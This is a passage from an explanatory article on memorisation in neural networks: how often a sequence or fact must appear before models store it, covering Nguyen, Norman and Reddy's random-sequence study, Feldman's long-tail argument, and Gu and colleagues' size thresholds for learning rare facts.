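Random sequences have no rule to find, so training on them shows how rarity affects memorisation. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy trained transformers on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits, with frequencies that followed a Zipf distribution with exponent 1. They counted a sequence as memorised once the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly.

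The models memorised the sequences roughly in order from most to least common. The number memorised grew in proportion to the number of parameters, at about one sequence per 100 parameters for 12-layer models and one per 200 for one-layer models, or about 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. By this estimate, a 12-layer model with a million parameters would memorise the 10,000 most common sequences, and a model twice as large would memorise the top 20,000. At exponent 1, doubling the model's size therefore halves the frequency below which a sequence is too rare to memorise.

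Rarer sequences also needed fewer repetitions, because the models became better at memorising as training went on. In 12-layer models, the number of repetitions needed was proportional to the sequence's rank to the power of −0.7. A sequence ten times rarer than another needed about a fifth as many repetitions, so it took only about twice as long to memorise.

The earlier estimate that a rare die takes 3,000 times as long to store as a common one assumed that both must appear the same number of times. If dice followed the pattern seen with the random sequences, the rare one would take only about 11 times as long. But that pattern holds only until the model reaches its capacity, and a die may be harder to store than a fixed sequence because its rolls differ each time.

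To confirm that the models had improved at memorising, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy replaced all the sequences partway through training. Accuracy fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen at the start. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new sequences after a single presentation. The attention heads seem to have learned a general way to represent any sequence, making new ones easier to store.

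Common sequences therefore helped the models memorise rare ones, whereas in Huang and colleagues' theory, common tasks only competed with rare ones. The random sequences share no content, but the models can store them all in the same way. New sequences still displaced the original set, which the models forgot after the switch.

Nguyen, Norman and Reddy note that their exact figures may depend on the accuracy threshold, the sequence length and the training settings. Their largest 12-layer models also failed to train properly at the learning rate they used.

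### Why rare examples can be worth memorising

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a classifier may have to memorise rare examples to classify new examples well. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for instance, include many species seen from different angles and in different settings. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so a dataset contains many singletons, each the only example from its subpopulation.

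A singleton may come from a subpopulation with a frequency of around 1/n, in which case more examples from it are likely to appear later, and memorising the singleton's label will help with them. It may also come from a subpopulation so rare that memorising its label is practically useless. The learner can't tell which from one example, so it has to memorise both kinds to avoid missing the useful ones.

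Feldman defines memorisation by what happens when the example is absent from training:

memorisation = P(model gives the label after training with the example) − P(model gives it after training without the example)

He then proves that each singleton a model fails to fit raises its expected error on new data by at least τ, the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. For 50,000 subpopulations with a Zipf distribution and n = 50,000 examples, τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are singletons. With ten equally common classes, a model that doesn't fit the singletons has an error about 7 percentage points above the lowest possible error of about 15%.

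In follow-up work, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found memorised examples in several image datasets. Removing them from training reduced accuracy significantly. They also found pairs of unusual, similar-looking images, one in the training set and one in the test set, where the model classified the test image correctly only if it had been trained on the other. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this research, cautions that it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets.

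The argument holds only if the learner can't predict a singleton's label from the rest of the data. Dice don't meet this condition when the prompt contains rolls, because a network that has learned to count can use those rolls to make its prediction. The comparison task meets the condition only until the model learns the ranking, after which it no longer needs the individual pairs.

Feldman's theory also leaves out capacity. Its ideal learner can memorise every singleton, whereas a small network can memorise only some of them. He points out that compressing a model or limiting its memorisation can reduce accuracy most on the least common groups.

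### How "too rare to learn" changes with model size

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, measured how the threshold for learning rare facts depends on model size. They trained Pythia models on web text mixed with invented biographies. When biographies of 320,000 people made up 20% of the data, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing from them, even after seeing each about 3,000 times. As model size increased, recall jumped from almost none of the facts to most of them.

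Their explanation resembles the utility rule. If the loss on web text falls as A/M^α with capacity M, a little more capacity reduces it at a rate of αA/M^(α+1). Using that capacity for a fact is worthwhile only if the fact is frequent enough to reduce the loss by more, which gives

threshold frequency ∝ 1/M^(α+1)

The example with the common and the rare task follows the same formula. The common task's remaining loss falls roughly as 1/N, so α is 1 and the threshold frequency falls as 1/N². For web text, Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.283, which predicts a threshold exponent of 1.283. They measured 1.152 on biographies of varying frequency. With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times as rare.

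Each fact's share of the data matters more than the total amount of factual text. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of 1.28 million biographies. When Gu and colleagues discarded half of them, so that each remaining biography appeared twice as often, the model scored 37%.

Gu and colleagues found similar abrupt changes when the models had to calculate the slope between two randomly chosen points. The prompt contains the coordinates but not the formula, so a model has to learn this rare rule in its weights. Larger versions of existing Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models also answered questions about more obscure subjects, but the rate of improvement differed between families. These results are less precise because they used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often a fact appeared in training.

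Thresholds measured in small transformers therefore apply to those networks. The storage limit K₂* of about 7,000 Markov chains comes from a network with about 91,000 weights, and the chance-level recall of rare Omniglot characters comes from a single model size. A larger model could probably store some of the tasks that these networks had to estimate from context. For tasks that can't be inferred from the prompt, a small model's failure is weak evidence that a larger one would fail. Gu and colleagues give the same warning to developers who use small models to choose training data for larger ones.

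The threshold in a large model is much harder to predict. If a model grows from 100,000 to 100 billion parameters, a factor of a million, an exponent of 1, as for the random sequences, lowers the threshold frequency by the same factor. The two exponents for biographies lower it by a factor of about 8 million or 50 million. None of these exponents comes from tasks such as dice or Markov chains. Storing these tasks helps a model less, because it can also estimate them from context.

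*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that Muon, a newer optimiser, learns rare classes better than the widely used Adam. Changing the optimiser could therefore also change the threshold, even with the same model and data.
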